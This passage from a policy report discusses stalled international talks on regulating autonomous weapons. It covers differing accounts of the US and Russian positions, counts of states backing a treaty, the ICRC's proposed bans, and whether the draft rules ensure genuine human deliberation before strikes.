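Accounts of the American role differ. According to RBC-Ukraine (2026), diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had stalled in bad faith while the United States looked for a text everyone could accept. Løvold holds both countries responsible. Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a repost of a report by the German outlet heise, says that the United States wanted five years instead of two and, like Russia and Israel, rejects binding rules on principle. These accounts are compatible if the United States opposed a treaty but was willing to accept weaker wording that Russia still resisted.

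The number of states seeking a treaty also depends on what is counted. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, a majority. The Guardian reported more than 100 in November. In October, 163 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on rules, while the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. A state could vote for that resolution without wanting the rules to be binding.

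States are hard to sort into two camps. The Guardian listed Germany with Britain and France among those preferring a non-binding agreement, but the German foreign ministry told heise that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol, while not excluding other outcomes. The Guardian also listed China as supporting a new protocol or open to one, although China had abstained in October.

The ICRC wants a treaty that goes further than the experts' report. It would ban weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and any autonomous weapon that people set off or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, because other objects can change status before the strike. For example, a bus that carried troops in the morning can go back to carrying civilians.

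### Deliberation or a person's presence

An officer could comply with most of these rules without deliberating. The directive requires a design that allows judgment, but an officer with 20 seconds per target may exercise very little. A responsible chain of command existed in Minab, and people with the authority to stop the strike approved it. None of the rules sets a minimum review time, a maximum workload or a duty to consult evidence from outside the file, though these mattered in the recorded cases of rushed and failed reviews. The Geneva text does not cover target lists produced by decision-support systems, because a person makes the final decision.

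The limits on area, duration and target type do more to require human judgment, because someone must consider where the weapon will search and for how long. But a commander can set the search area in a minute without finding out who lives there.

People who can deactivate a weapon after launch can still call off the strike, provided that someone is receiving information that could change the decision. A self-destruct timer does not let anyone reconsider the strike.

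For a commander who deliberates before launch, the loss of the language on predictability and reliability may matter more than the disputed clause on human review, because the commander's judgment depends on knowing how the weapon will behave. A reviewer who only has to check targets could do so by glancing at a screen. According to the chair of the expert group, its report still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects, which keeps part of the lost language in weaker form.

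The ICRC's proposed bans depend less on how well anyone deliberates, since they would keep autonomous weapons away from the targets whose status is most likely to change. They would not have protected the pupils in Minab, because officers had chosen the building as a target themselves.
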